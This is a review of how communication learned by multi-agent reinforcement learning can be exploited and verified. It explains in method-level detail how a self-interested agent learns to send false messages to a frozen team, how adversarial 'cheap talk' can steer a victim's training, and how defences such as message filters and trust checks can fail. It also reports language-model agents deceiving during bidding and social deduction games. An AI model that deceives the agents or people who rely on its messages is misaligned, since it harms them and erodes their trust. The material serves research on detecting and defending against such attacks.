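# How communication protocols learned by multi-agent reinforcement learning can be exploited, and how they could be verified

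## How agents learn to communicate, and who can exploit the result

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several agents act in one environment and learn from reward. An agent is a program that receives observations and picks actions according to a policy, which is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. In many problems, each agent observes only part of the environment. For example, a program guarding one segment of a computer network observes only the traffic there. Such agents often do better if they can send each other messages about their observations. Designers can define the code for these messages by hand, or they can supply symbols with no preset meaning, which the agents learn to use during training. The second approach produces a learned protocol, which maps observations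 to messages and messages to actions.

*Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and Zhong, 2025) contrasts learned protocols with engineered ones, which have explicit specifications and theoretical guarantees but adapt poorly when conditions change. A learned protocol has no written specification of what its messages mean, so nobody can simply check a message against one. This makes learned protocols both open to exploitation and hard to verify.

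### The decision problem

Researchers usually model a cooperating team as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sets out how it runs. At each time step the world is in some state s, which no agent sees directly. Agent i receives a private observation oᵢ that depends on the state, and it chooses an action aᵢ. The actions of all the agents together determine, with some randomness, the next state, and the team receives a reward r. Each agent chooses from the history of what it has itself seen and done, since one observation rarely settles what the state is. The team's goal is the policy for each agent that maximises the expected return,

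J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where the discount factor γ, at most 1, gives later rewards less weight. Exact solutions are out of reach for all but tiny cases, because the effort grows roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. Learning algorithms sample experience instead.

Communication adds one element. In the version of Vindbjerg, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth*, each agent outputs a pair, a physical action and a message:

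(aᵢ, mᵢ) = πᵢ(oᵢ, m₋ᵢ),

where πᵢ is the agent's policy and m₋ᵢ stands for the messages that the others sent one step earlier. The next state depends on the physical actions alone. It helps to split the policy in two, as *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does: a message policy turns the sender's observation into a message, and an action policy turns the listener's observation and the messages it has received into an action. Most agents are sender and listener at once.

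Game theorists call messages of this kind cheap talk because sending them does not directly change any agent's reward. A message, honest or not, can therefore affect rewards only through the listener's action policy.

In Amato's setting all agents receive the same reward, so a sender that misleads a team-mate into a worse outcome shares the loss. With individual rewards, the sender may not share that loss. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) give each agent its own reward. They first train a team to maximise the sum of these rewards, then replace one member with a self-interested agent that learns only from its own reward. This agent learns to mislead the others, even though harming them is not a goal in itself.

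### How training produces a protocol

Early work on communicating agents mostly fixed the protocol in advance. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael et al., 2016) showed that deep neural networks could learn their own, and its two methods are still the field's reference points.

One test problem is an old riddle. Each day a warden puts a randomly chosen prisoner in a room with a light switch. The prisoner may flip the switch, and may also announce that every prisoner has now been in the room. If the announcement is correct, all the prisoners go free, but a false one gets them all killed. The switch can carry a one-bit message, and the prisoners must work out how to use it. In the training version, the reward is 1 for a correct announcement, −1 for a false one, and 0 for making none.

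Learning to communicate is hard because agents must learn to send and interpret signals at the same time. A sender that finds a useful signal earns no reward unless the listener happens to act on it correctly, and without reward the sender stops using it. Blind search is also impractical because the number of possible joint policies is too large. Foerster and colleagues calculated 4 to the power 88,572 for a riddle with four prisoners.

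Their simpler method, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), treats a message as one more action. Each agent's network estimates the future reward of every physical action and, separately, of every message. Sender and receiver both learn by trial and error. Each usually picks the action and message with the highest estimates, occasionally picks at random, and uses the reward that follows to correct its estimates.

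Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) uses the listener's errors to train the sender. During training, the sender's network outputs a real number, which passes into the listener's network with some added noise. When the listener mispredicts the reward, the algorithm traces the error back through the message, computes how a slightly different message would have reduced it, and adjusts the sender's parameters in that direction. After training, a threshold turns each number into a bit, 1 if the number is positive and 0 if not. The noise during training drives the numbers into two clusters that remain distinct after rounding.

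A toy problem in the same paper shows why trial and error can stall. The sender sees a random bit s₁, and the listener sees another, s₂, and chooses an action a. The reward is (−1) to the power s₁ + s₂ + a, so it is 1 when the sum is even and −1 when it is odd. Until the listener can interpret the messages, the average reward is zero whatever message the sender chooses, so the sender has no reason to prefer one. The gradient that DIAL passes back depends on what the listener saw and did in each case, so it does not average out to zero.

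With three prisoners, both methods found an optimal protocol within 5,000 episodes. With four, RIAL agents that each trained a separate network did no better than agents without a switch, while DIAL agents that shared one set of parameters did best. Foerster and colleagues also decoded the protocol that DIAL had found for three prisoners. From the third day on, the switch encodes whether one or two prisoners have been in the room before. A newcomer who reads "two" can immediately announce that all three have visited. A single false bit at that moment could therefore lose the game for everyone, even if each honest prisoner had followed the policy.

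DIAL needs the agents connected only while they learn. According to Amato, this arrangement, called centralised training with decentralised execution, is the most common one in MARL. For example, Vindbjerg and colleagues train with a critic, a network that takes every agent's observations, actions and messages as input and estimates the team's return. The critic is not used after training. The deployed system consists of the agents' policies, which are frozen so that they no longer update, and the message channel between them.

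Messages can be discrete, meaning a symbol or string of symbols from a fixed list, or continuous, meaning a vector of real numbers. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, explain that a continuous channel in effect joins two agents into one large network, in which each has access to the other's internal states. With discrete symbols, each agent has to treat the others as part of its environment and learn from reward alone. Both kinds are in current use. Vindbjerg and colleagues' agents send 32 real numbers per message, while the agents in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) pick one of K symbols. An attacker can change a vector slightly, but can only change a symbol by replacing it with a different one.

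Neither kind is easy to read. Lazaridou and Baroni describe an experiment in which two agents learned to tell each other which of two photographs was the target. The agents then did nearly as well on pictures of random noise. Their symbols probably carried comparisons of shallow visual features, and had never stood for "dog" or "car". Training yields a code that is good enough for the task, and we have no reason to expect more of it.

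### Why a listener relies on what it receives

A trained listener favours the action with the highest expected return, given its observation and the messages it receives. That expectation is an average over the situations that came up in training, and in ordinary cooperative training every sender was a team-mate using the same protocol. If "on" went with two earlier visitors, then "on" raises the estimated value of announcing. Senders' honesty never varied, so reward could not train the network to estimate it separately or respond to it. When a different sender uses the channel, its messages no longer reliably reflect the state of the world, but the listener still responds to them as it did in training.

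*Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adds the practical reason that listeners have little to test messages against, because the messages are opaque learned codes that feed directly into the policy. Even the usual remedies for bad radio links, such as reusing the last message or predicting a missing one, assume that any message that arrives is authentic. A false message can also affect how the listener interprets later ones, because it enters the listener's memory of past communication.

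Agents vary in how much they rely on each other's messages. Popa, Taylor and Al Mallah (2026), in *Learning Communication Between Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to defend a simulated computer network, with one agent on each machine. In their logs, agents analysed and restored machines based only on what other agents had reported. Using the same simulator, Contractor, Li and Al Mallah (2025), in *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, found that agents in the simpler games never settled on a consistent way of communicating. An attacker can't exploit a message that no agent uses, so a team's dependence on its communication channel needs to be measured.

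Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, split the two facts needed to answer a question between two agents and let one pass the other a message of four vectors. Accuracy was 80.8 per cent with the right message and 46.8 per cent with a message taken from a different question. These agents were language models, not MARL teams, but the drop shows that the listener acted on the message's content even when it had nothing to do with the question.

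### Two meanings of consensus

"Consensus" has two meanings in this literature. In consensus learning, agents converge on parameters during training. In *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee and Panagou (2026) study teams in which each agent sees only its own reward, although the goal is to maximise the team's average reward. Each agent repeatedly updates its parameter estimates from its own reward, then averages them with its neighbours' estimates. The messages are these parameter estimates.

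The other meaning is agreement on a joint decision while the team acts. Mao, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *IBGP*, give the example of predators hunting prey that can kill a lone attacker. The predators should attack only if enough of them do so together. The agents exchange proposals for several rounds, and then each one acts or holds back. The problem is based on the Byzantine generals problem, a classic puzzle in distributed computing in which armies must agree on one plan even though some of the generals are traitors. The term "Byzantine agent" comes from this puzzle and means a participant that may deviate from the agreed procedure in any way.

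An agent that lies during a joint decision can spoil that decision, but lying during consensus learning can have a longer effect because the false values enter the averages that shape the team's policies. The team may keep using those policies long after the lying agent has left.

### Where learned communication is in use

Cyber defence is one of the more developed applications, though still in simulation. Contractor and colleagues placed one defender in each part of a company network and let the defenders exchange one-bit messages. On the largest network, their agents scored −26.4 on average (0 would mean no damage and no wasted effort), against −43.4 for a standard method that learned from the state of the whole network. A defender may run its "analyse" action once it has detected a threat itself or received any message from another defender. Needless analysis lowers the reward, so a false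 alarm could do harm without any intrusion.

MARL is also used in wireless networking. *Learning Power Control Protocol for In-Factory 6G Subnetworks* (2025) uses it to learn how radio cells on a factory floor should set their transmission power, and *LLM4MAC* (2025) trains agents to develop rules for how devices take turns on a channel. *Consensus-based Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Random Access Network Optimization* (2025) applies consensus learning to a similar channel-sharing problem, partly because neighbours exchange fewer parameters than under centralised training.

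Robotics has been slower to adopt learned protocols. Vindbjerg and colleagues train simulated robots to inspect objects together, but *Latent Telepathy* (2026) notes that the multi-robot systems in service today send one another their current or intended positions, which have a fixed meaning. Learned communication may become more widespread among language-model agents. *Beyond tokens* (2026) surveys systems in which one model passes its internal numerical states directly to another instead of writing text. This gives them the same kind of opaque continuous channel that MARL researchers have studied since 2016.

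### Who can exploit a learned protocol

Exploiters differ in what they can access, what they want, and whether the other agents are still learning during the attack. Blumenkamp and Prorok's self-interested agent is a full member of the team. A compromised agent is a member that an attacker has taken over to send false messages under a legitimate identity. An outsider attacks the links between agents instead. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) models an adversary that alters only the messages reaching one chosen listener and must avoid detection.

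*Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that a single agent that is active while the others learn can lead them all to optimise an objective of its choosing. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues warn that agents can also coordinate attacks in which each one's part looks harmless on its own. They argue more generally that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system.

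| Exploiter | Access | Aim | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested member | Its own messages and actions, as a legitimate member | More reward for itself; harm to the others is a side effect | Typically learns against team-mates whose policies are already frozen |
| Compromised member | A legitimate member's identity and messages, sometimes its actions too | Whatever the attacker wants, often to break coordination | Usually after training, while the team acts |
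| Outsider who alters messages | The links between agents, or only those into one listener | To push listeners into bad actions without detection | After training, at moments it can choose |
| Sender active during training | Messages or parameter estimates that others learn from | To shape the policies the others end up with | During training; the effects can persist afterwards |
| Group of attackers | Several members or links, and some way to coordinate | A shared goal that no single part reveals | During training or afterwards |

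A listening agent may be unable to tell a forged message sent by a hijacked team-mate from one sent by an outsider, but the two attacks need different defences. Cryptographic authentication can expose an outsider who replaces a message in transit, but not a hijacked team-mate, whose credentials are genuine. Guarantees also depend on which row of the table applies. Lee and Panagou prove that learning reaches the same result as it would without an attack, but they assume that every agent is honest and that the attacker can corrupt only a limited number of transmissions at each step.

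## A self-interested agent that learns to mislead its team

Training can push a self-interested agent's messages towards the truth or away from it, depending on how the agent's reward relates to the listener's. Economists worked out much of this decades before anyone trained neural networks to communicate.

### How much information survives when interests diverge

Lazaridou and Baroni point out that cheap talk, besides being free to send, doesn't commit the sender to any action and can't be verified by the listener. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) asked what a listener can still learn under these conditions. In their model, a well-informed sender signals to a receiver, whose action determines how well both of them do. At equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, the sender reports only which of several ranges the truth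 falls in. The more similar the two sides' preferences are, the more informative the signal can be.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through a standard case. The truth is a number θ, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver chooses a number y and loses (y − θ)². The sender loses (y − θ − b)², so it wants y to be b above the truth. Exact reports can't last, because if the receiver took them at face value, the sender would report θ + b. A receiver that expected this would subtract b, and the sender would then exaggerate further.

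Coarse reports can last. With b = 0.1, suppose the sender reports only "low" (below 0.3) or "high" (above 0.3). The receiver's best replies are the midpoints of the two ranges, 0.15 and 0.65. A sender that observes exactly 0.3 wants the receiver to choose 0.4, which is equally far from both replies. Below 0.3 it does better with "low" and above 0.3 with "high", so it has no reason to lie. The most ranges that any equilibrium can support is the largest whole number N for which

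2bN(N − 1) < 1.

A bias of 0.05 allows three ranges and a bias of 0.1 allows two. A bias of 0.25 allows only one, which covers every case, so the receiver learns nothing from it. Bandwidth does not appear in the formula, so a wider channel would not help.

An equilibrium without communication, which game theorists call babbling, exists at every value of b, even zero. If the receiver ignores all messages, the sender gains nothing by choosing them carefully, and if the messages are random, the receiver gains nothing by reading them. In Garrido-Merchán's view, a training run that ends with an unused channel has converged to babbling rather than failed to converge.

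The theory assumes a receiver with rational expectations, one that knows how the sender's messages relate to the truth. A receiver with a frozen policy lacks this knowledge about a new sender. The formula therefore limits what agents can tell each other while they all adapt, but not how badly a new sender can mislead a receiver that has stopped learning.

### Selfish agents that never start to communicate

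In *Emergent Communication Through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) had two neural network agents bargain over how to divide a random pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent knew only its own values for the items. The agents alternated for between four and ten turns, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing. The researchers varied whether the agents could see each other's proposals, which were binding once accepted, and whether they could exchange strings of arbitrary symbols, which were not binding.

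Selfish agents, each trained on its own reward, made no use of the free symbols. With only these symbols, they reached 75 per cent of the maximum joint reward, compared with 77 per cent with no channel. Most of their messages repeated a single symbol. When they could also see proposals, they reached 87 per cent. Prosocial agents, trained on the sum of both rewards, reached 99 per cent with the free symbols and 95 per cent with no channel.

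Cao and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict the agents' private values from the messages. Its accuracy for the agent that moved second was 81 per cent with prosocial pairs but 25 per cent with selfish pairs, little better than the 20 per cent it achieved from blank input.

A selfish agent could also exploit a generous partner. In a further experiment, one agent trained with a community of ten, some selfish and some prosocial. When agents could communicate only through the free symbols, a selfish agent playing the prosocial members collected 97 to 100 per cent of the reward available to it. It probably didn't need deceptive messages, because a partner that values the other agent's gains as highly as its own has little reason to bargain for a larger share.

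Selfish agents do sometimes learn to communicate. Cao and colleagues suspected that theirs did not partly because the games were one-off, so nobody could punish a liar later. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) reports that standard learning algorithms can produce communication between partly competing agents, in proportion to how far their interests overlap. In Cao's selfish pairs, neither agent had ever learned to rely on the symbols, so there was nobody to mislead, but a selfish agent can mislead a listener that already relies on the channel.

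### A worked example

Suppose a resource worth 1 is at site A or site B with equal probability. The sender sees where it is and always goes there. The listener sees nothing and goes to the site named in the message. If both arrive at the resource, they split its value.

| What happens | Sender earns | Listener earns |
|---|---|---|
| The sender names the right site and the listener follows | 0.5 | 0.5 |
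| The sender names the wrong site and the listener follows | 1 | 0 |
| The listener ignores the message and picks a site at random | 0.75 on average | 0.25 on average |

The payoffs in the last row are averages, because a guessing listener finds the resource half the time and then gets half of it. In every row the two payoffs add up to 1, so the sender loses whatever the listener gains from good information. The sender earns least when it tells the truth and the listener believes it, so it would never help to build an honest protocol from scratch.

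Losing its credibility would not deter this sender either. If the listener ignored it forever after the first lie, the sender would earn 1 once and 0.75 from then on, which is still more than earning 0.5 every time. Punishment works only if the sender needs the listener's attention for something else, for instance because some jobs require two agents.

Suppose the listener meets many senders that it can't tell apart, and a share q of them are honest. Following the message earns the listener 0.5q on average, ignoring it earns 0.25, and going to the opposite site earns 0.5(1 − q). Following is the best choice as long as q exceeds one half. If one sender in ten lies, a listener that follows expects 0.45, which is more than the 0.25 it would get by ignoring the message, so learning from average reward gives it no reason to change. Each liar earns 1. If most senders lied, the listener would do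 best to go to the opposite site every time, and at q = 0 it would earn 0.5, the same as if every sender were honest and it followed the message.

The sender gains from lying only because the agents compete for the resource. If every agent that arrived got the full value, the sender would earn 1 whether it lied or not, and training would favour neither.

Ordinary cooperative training corresponds to q = 1. If training then stops and one sender's incentives change, the listener keeps following.

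### Training one agent against a frozen team

Blumenkamp and Prorok simulated this situation. They froze the trained team's policies before the self-interested replacement started learning, so only the replacement could adapt.

Each agent encodes its observation as a vector of numbers and sends the vector to every agent within range. Each listener combines its neighbours' vectors into a weighted sum and processes the result with learned weights. Information can also pass from neighbour to neighbour over several hops. The listener uses the final result to set the probability of each of its actions. Because it sums the vectors, it has no direct way to tell which neighbour contributed what.

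Every step from the sender's observation to the listener's action is differentiable, as in DIAL. An algorithm can therefore compute how a small change in the sender's parameters would change a team-mate's action. The self-interested agent, n, trains with the gradient

gₙ = E[ Σⱼ ∇ log πⱼ(aⱼ | z) · Aₙ(s) ],

where the sum runs over all agents j, including n itself. The term πⱼ(aⱼ | z) is the probability that agent j gave to the action it took, given the agents' observations z. Aₙ(s), the advantage, estimates how much better than expected things went for agent n. The symbol ∇ stands for the derivative with respect to agent n's own parameters, since all the others are frozen.

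When j is n, this is ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns to repeat actions that led to high returns. When j is a team-mate, agent n's parameters can affect the action only through messages. If the team-mate turned left and agent n then did well, the update changes agent n's messages so that the team-mate turns left more often in that situation. Blumenkamp and Prorok prove that, under standard conditions, this procedure converges to a local maximum of agent n's expected return.

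No term in the gradient rewards a false message or a loss to the team. The method therefore differs from the deceptive reinforcement learning that *AI Deception* (2025) describes, in which the training objective explicitly includes manipulating an observer's beliefs. The algorithm needs extensive access during training because it must differentiate through the team-mates' networks, but afterwards the agent only has to send messages.

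### What the selfish agent gained

Blumenkamp and Prorok used three tasks on a grid. In the coverage task, six agents explore a map of 24 by 24 cells, 40 per cent of which are obstacles, and an agent receives a reward of 1 for entering a cell that no agent has visited. Each agent observes only nearby obstacles, its own position and the cells it has visited, so it depends on messages to know where the others have been. In split coverage, a wall with a single gap divides the map, all the agents start on the left, and only cells on the right give a reward. In path planning, each of 16 agents in a small warehouse must reach its own goal. An agent receives a reward of 1 for every time step it spends at its goal, and no two agents can occupy the same cell.

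The table shows average returns per agent over 100 test episodes.

| Task | Group | Team alone, with messages | Team alone, no messages | Selfish agent present but silent | Selfish agent sends messages | After the team retrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Team | 67.1 | 63.2 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Coverage | Selfish agent | – | – | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Split coverage | Team | 52.9 | 38.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
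| Split coverage | Selfish agent | – | – | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Path planning | Team | 29.1 | 22.4 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |
| Path planning | Selfish agent | – | – | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

In the coverage task, the selfish agent earned 45.5 when it could not send messages and 103.7 when it could, a gain of 128 per cent. The gain was 229 per cent in split coverage and 112 per cent in path planning. The team's average in coverage fell from 67.1 to 45.6.

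That last comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the messages. The coverage map has about 346 free cells and each gives a reward only once, so six agents could average at most about 58. The 67.1 must therefore be an average over fewer agents, and five would be consistent with that figure. If so, part of the drop comes from adding another agent that competes for cells. A cleaner comparison keeps the same agents and changes only whether the selfish one can send messages. When it could, the team lost 13.0 in coverage, 12.7 in split coverage and 19.1 in path planning.

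In coverage and path planning, these losses are about three times what the team had gained from messages, which had raised its average by only 3.9 and 6.7 respectively. A team that learns with messages may never find ways to manage without them, as a team that learns without them has to.

The two coverage tasks also behave much like the worked example, in which a lie moves value from listener to sender without destroying any. In split coverage, the five cooperative agents and the selfish one together earned about 265 whether or not the selfish agent sent messages. In ordinary coverage, the total fell only from 339 to 332 when it did. The selfish agent's messages did far more damage in path planning, where they raised its own return by 19.9 but cut the combined return of its 15 team-mates by about 287. Agents that wander off course can block one another, and the selfish agent's reward does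 not reflect that damage.

### What its messages contained

Blumenkamp and Prorok needed more than higher returns to show that the messages were false, so they trained a decoder, a separate network that reconstructs an agent's observation from its message. They trained it on the cooperative agents' messages, using 50,000 samples, and then applied it to every agent's messages.

The reconstructed maps matched what the cooperative agents had observed, but not what the selfish agent had observed. In the coverage tasks, the selfish agent sent false information about where it had been, and in path planning it sent a false goal.

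A second decoder provides some evidence that the selfish agent's messages were false, and not just written in a code of its own. The first decoder knew only the team's code, so it would have decoded messages badly in either case. Blumenkamp and Prorok trained the second decoder on the combined signal inside each listener, to reconstruct the listener's estimate of which cells the whole team had covered. These estimates became wrong once the selfish agent could send messages. The frozen listeners interpreted its vectors by the team's code, just as the first decoder did, so the messages were false in the only code the listeners used.

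Blumenkamp and Prorok also tested the selfish agent without competition. They put it alone in one half of a divided map and the team in the other, and kept the communication links intact. The selfish agent could take nothing from the others, and both sides did equally well whether or not it could send messages. An attacker trained purely to do harm would still have had a reason to mislead the team.

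This result narrows the risk, because a self-interested agent learns to mislead only when rewards come from a limited pool or agents get in each other's way. Designers can look for these conditions before deployment, but many practical tasks have them, such as those where robots share corridors or radio devices share a channel.

### Whether the team learned to detect lies

When Blumenkamp and Prorok let the team resume training alongside the selfish agent, the selfish agent lost its advantage. In the coverage task, the team recovered to 60.8, and the selfish agent dropped to 32.9, below the 45.5 it had earned without communicating. The selfish agent's messages also did not hurt the retrained team's performance.

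The retrained team may have learned to recognise false messages, or it may have started ignoring all messages. If it ignored them all, it should score about as well as a team trained without a channel. In the coverage task, the retrained team scored 60.8 and the team trained without a channel scored 63.2, so this task cannot rule out the simpler explanation, that the retrained team ignored all messages. The comparison is a little unfair to the retrained team, which probably had an extra competitor for the cells.

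In split coverage, the retrained team scored 50.8, close to its original 52.9 and above the 38.9 of the team without messages. Its members were apparently still using one another's messages, although the scores of the team without messages varied widely, with a standard deviation of 11.0. The path-planning results also suggest this, but the evidence is weaker. The retrained team scored 27.1 and the team without messages scored 22.4, with standard deviations of 5.0 and 6.6, so the two ranges overlap.

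The team may also have changed how it encoded messages, so that the old lies no longer had the same effect. *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (Piazza and Behzadan, 2023) found some evidence for this in the same simulator. Piazza and Behzadan built a filter that learned what the team's normal messages looked like and rejected unusual ones. It worked on the original team but not after retraining, most likely because the honest agents' messages had changed too.

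A changed code would explain how a team can neutralise one member's lies even though each listener receives only a sum of messages. It would also be a fragile defence, because the selfish agent could train again on the new code. Blumenkamp and Prorok showed that a team can adapt to a liar it has already encountered, but they left the case in which both sides keep learning to future work, so it is unknown how the team would fare then.

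An operator who freezes a team before deployment loses even this protection. Before release, the operator can use the same method to test what a selfish member could gain.

### Paying agents for influence

One remedy for babbling is to pay agents for having an effect on others. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the sender a bonus for every message that changed what a listener did. The sender's message policy trains on

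r = αe + βc,

where e is the sender's ordinary reward from the environment, c is the influence bonus, and α and β are weights. The bonus is

c = Σⱼ D[ p(aⱼ | m, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ].

The first distribution gives listener j's action probabilities in situation sⱼ after the message m that the sender sent. The second averages these probabilities over the messages the sender could have sent instead. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another. The bonus is zero if the listener would act the same way whatever the message.

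Jaques and colleagues tested the idea in two games with five agents each. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if someone spends time cleaning a river, and in *Harvest*, apples stop growing back if agents pick them too fast. Agents that received a bonus for influential messages scored a combined 166 in *Cleanup* and 951 in *Harvest*, compared with 89 and 485 for standard agents. When agents had a channel but no bonus, their symbols had almost no connection with what listeners did next, which agrees with Cao's finding.

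An agent rewarded for changing others' behaviour might learn to manipulate them. Jaques and colleagues concede that an agent could influence others uncooperatively through its physical actions, but they argue that a listener can learn to ignore messages that don't help it, because its own policy trains only on reward from the environment. The sender then loses its influence and its bonus. They also found that the agents most open to influence tended to earn more, with correlations of 0.67 in *Cleanup* and 0.34 in *Harvest*. These figures pool 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, so some of the correlation may come from settings that made training work better overall.

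The argument is sound as long as the listener keeps learning and can tell senders apart. Both conditions held in these experiments, where every agent's symbol had a fixed place in the listener's input. Blumenkamp and Prorok's frozen team met neither condition. Its listeners could not learn to ignore anyone, and a sender with great influence over them harmed them badly.

In the worked example, a listener that follows messages goes to A after one message and to B after the other, so either message moves it from even odds to certainty. The influence score is therefore log 2, or one bit, whether the message is honest or a lie. The bonus doesn't depend on whether the message helped the listener, because the score measures only how much the listener's behaviour changed.

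The incentive to mislead has to come from the other term, e. In *Cleanup*, the best results came with α = 0, so the message policy was trained on influence alone and had nothing to gain from misleading a listener. In *Harvest*, α was 1, and the bonus had a weight of about 4.8. I would be wary of taking the success in *Harvest* as proof that honesty is stable, and Jaques and colleagues warn that agents might benefit from lying when they meet only once.

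 *Harvest* therefore tests the argument harder than *Cleanup* does, but only among agents that meet again and again.

*Emergent Communication under Competition* therefore distinguishes communication from manipulation. Garrido-Merchán adds that the bonus for influencing the listener doesn't remove babbling as an equilibrium. If the listener ignores every message, none has any influence, so the sender still has no reason to prefer one over another. The bonus does make training more likely to escape this state.

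### Checking messages against actions

A listener that can't verify a message may still be able to watch what the sender does next. Piazza and Behzadan built a defence on this idea and named it after theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and intend. Each agent in effect computes what it would do in the sender's place if the sender's report were true. If the sender does something else, the agent trusts it less.

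In their version, agents send their observations in a readable form instead of as learned codes. Suppose agent j reports the observation sⱼ and then acts. Agent i uses its own policy πᵢ and its own value estimate V to compute

ρ̂ = V(sⱼ, πᵢ(sⱼ)) − V(sⱼ, aⱼ),

where aⱼ is the action that agent i saw agent j take. The result is how much worse that action looks than the one agent i would have chosen. If it exceeds a threshold, the action counts as inconsistent with the report. Every agent starts an episode with full trust in the others, then raises or lowers it according to the record so far, and uses the resulting probability to decide whose messages to accept.

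In the worked example, a sender that reports the resource at A and then walks to B would fail this check. But by then the listener has acted on the false message, so the first lie still succeeds. The defence limits only repeated lying, and it works only where the listener can see the sender's movements.

Piazza and Behzadan tested the theory-of-mind defence in the coverage task with three cooperative agents and one self-interested agent. Before retraining, it did about as well as the message filter. After retraining, the filter became ineffective but the theory-of-mind defence kept working, because it judges actions and does not depend on what normal messages look like. In a control where the self-interested agent sent correct messages, the team did about as well as when that agent sent nothing, which indicates that most of the damage came from the false messages and not from the agent's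 presence.

The defence distrusted honest agents more often than it trusted the selfish one, though its accuracy improved as an episode went on. Rejecting honest messages also harms a team that depends on communication.

The defence also makes demanding assumptions. The agents must share one policy or have access to each other's policies, and they must keep the value estimates that designers normally discard after training. A third party must be able to confirm where each agent is. Replacing learned codes with readable observations also removes much of what made the protocol hard to check. The selfish agent had trained against a team without the defence. Piazza and Behzadan did not test an agent that trained against the trust rule, which might learn to act consistently most of the time and lie only when it would gain the most.

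Knowing who sent a message makes any such record more useful. In Cao's community experiment, some agents received a label that identified their partner. Their internal representations grouped partners by whether they were selfish or prosocial, although nobody had told the agents which were which. An agent can therefore learn something about another agent's incentives from its behaviour, if it meets that agent repeatedly and can recognise it.

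### Language-model agents with conflicting aims

Several 2026 papers study similar incentives among language-model agents, which communicate in ordinary language. The papers' results don't transfer directly to learned codes, because language models have already learned to persuade and deceive in earlier training, whereas Blumenkamp and Prorok's agent had to learn through reward to send false messages.

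*Evolving Deception* (2026) had models compete for work by submitting bids. In single-round bidding, the models deceived at rates above 0.84 even when nobody had told them they could. Explicit permission made their bids more deceptive (for GPT-5, the measured density of deception rose from 0.64 to 0.78) but didn't help them win. In the worked example, a lie benefits the speaker because the listener acts on it, and more lying brings no further benefit if the listener doesn't.

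*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the game *Among Us*, in which some players have hidden roles and the group votes on whom to remove. It treats deception as an action that shifts other agents' beliefs and votes, and measures it by its effect on the outcome. Blumenkamp and Prorok take a similar approach when they compare returns with and without messages.

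*Even More Deception* (2026) also uses social deduction games, and finds that giving agents misaligned objectives considerably changes their strategies and the results. The misalignment was still hard to detect from the agents' public messages, even though they were in plain language. An observer of a learned protocol would have to decode the messages before trying to detect misalignment in them.

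## Messages and hidden triggers that corrupt training

A sender can choose its messages to influence what the listener learns, so further training may not protect the listener. Further training did help in Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiment, where the selfish agent lost its advantage once the team resumed training, and Jaques and colleagues also expected listeners that keep learning to ignore unhelpful messages.

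Lu, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, built a sender of this kind and gave it very little power. Their listener, the victim, sees the full state s of its environment. The sender, the adversary, appends a message f(s), and the victim draws its action a from

a ~ π(· | s, f(s)).

The function f stays fixed while the victim trains. The adversary can't hide any part of the state, alter the rewards or the environment's dynamics, add randomness, see the victim's actions or read its parameters. Because f(s) depends only on s, which the victim already sees, the message contains no new information. Lu and colleagues compare this channel to tags that outsiders attach to content used to train recommender systems, or to billboards in the background of driving footage.

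### Why the attack needs a neural network

Some learners store their policy in a lookup table, with a separate entry for every pair of state and message. Lu and colleagues prove that the adversary has no influence on such a learner if the entries for each state start out the same for every message.

To see why, imagine two copies of the victim, one that receives f(s) and one that receives g(s). In any state, each copy uses and updates only the entry for the message it receives. Those entries start equal, so both copies choose actions and encounter states and rewards with the same probabilities, and they update in the same way. The entries in use therefore stay equal throughout training, and the message affects only where in the table the victim stores what it learns.

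A neural network has no separate entries, so an update for one state also changes its output for others. A simple linear learner shows how an adversary can use this. Suppose the victim estimates the value of a state as w·s + u·m, where m is the message and w and u are learned weights. If it corrects an error δ at state s with step size η, its estimate for another state s′ changes by

ηδ [ s·s′ + f(s)·f(s′) ].

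The adversary controls the second product through its messages. If it sends similar messages in two states, whatever the victim learns about one carries over to the other. If it sends opposite messages, a correction to one can push the other the wrong way. If the victim uses a lookup table, the whole bracket is zero for any two different states, so learning about one does not affect the other.

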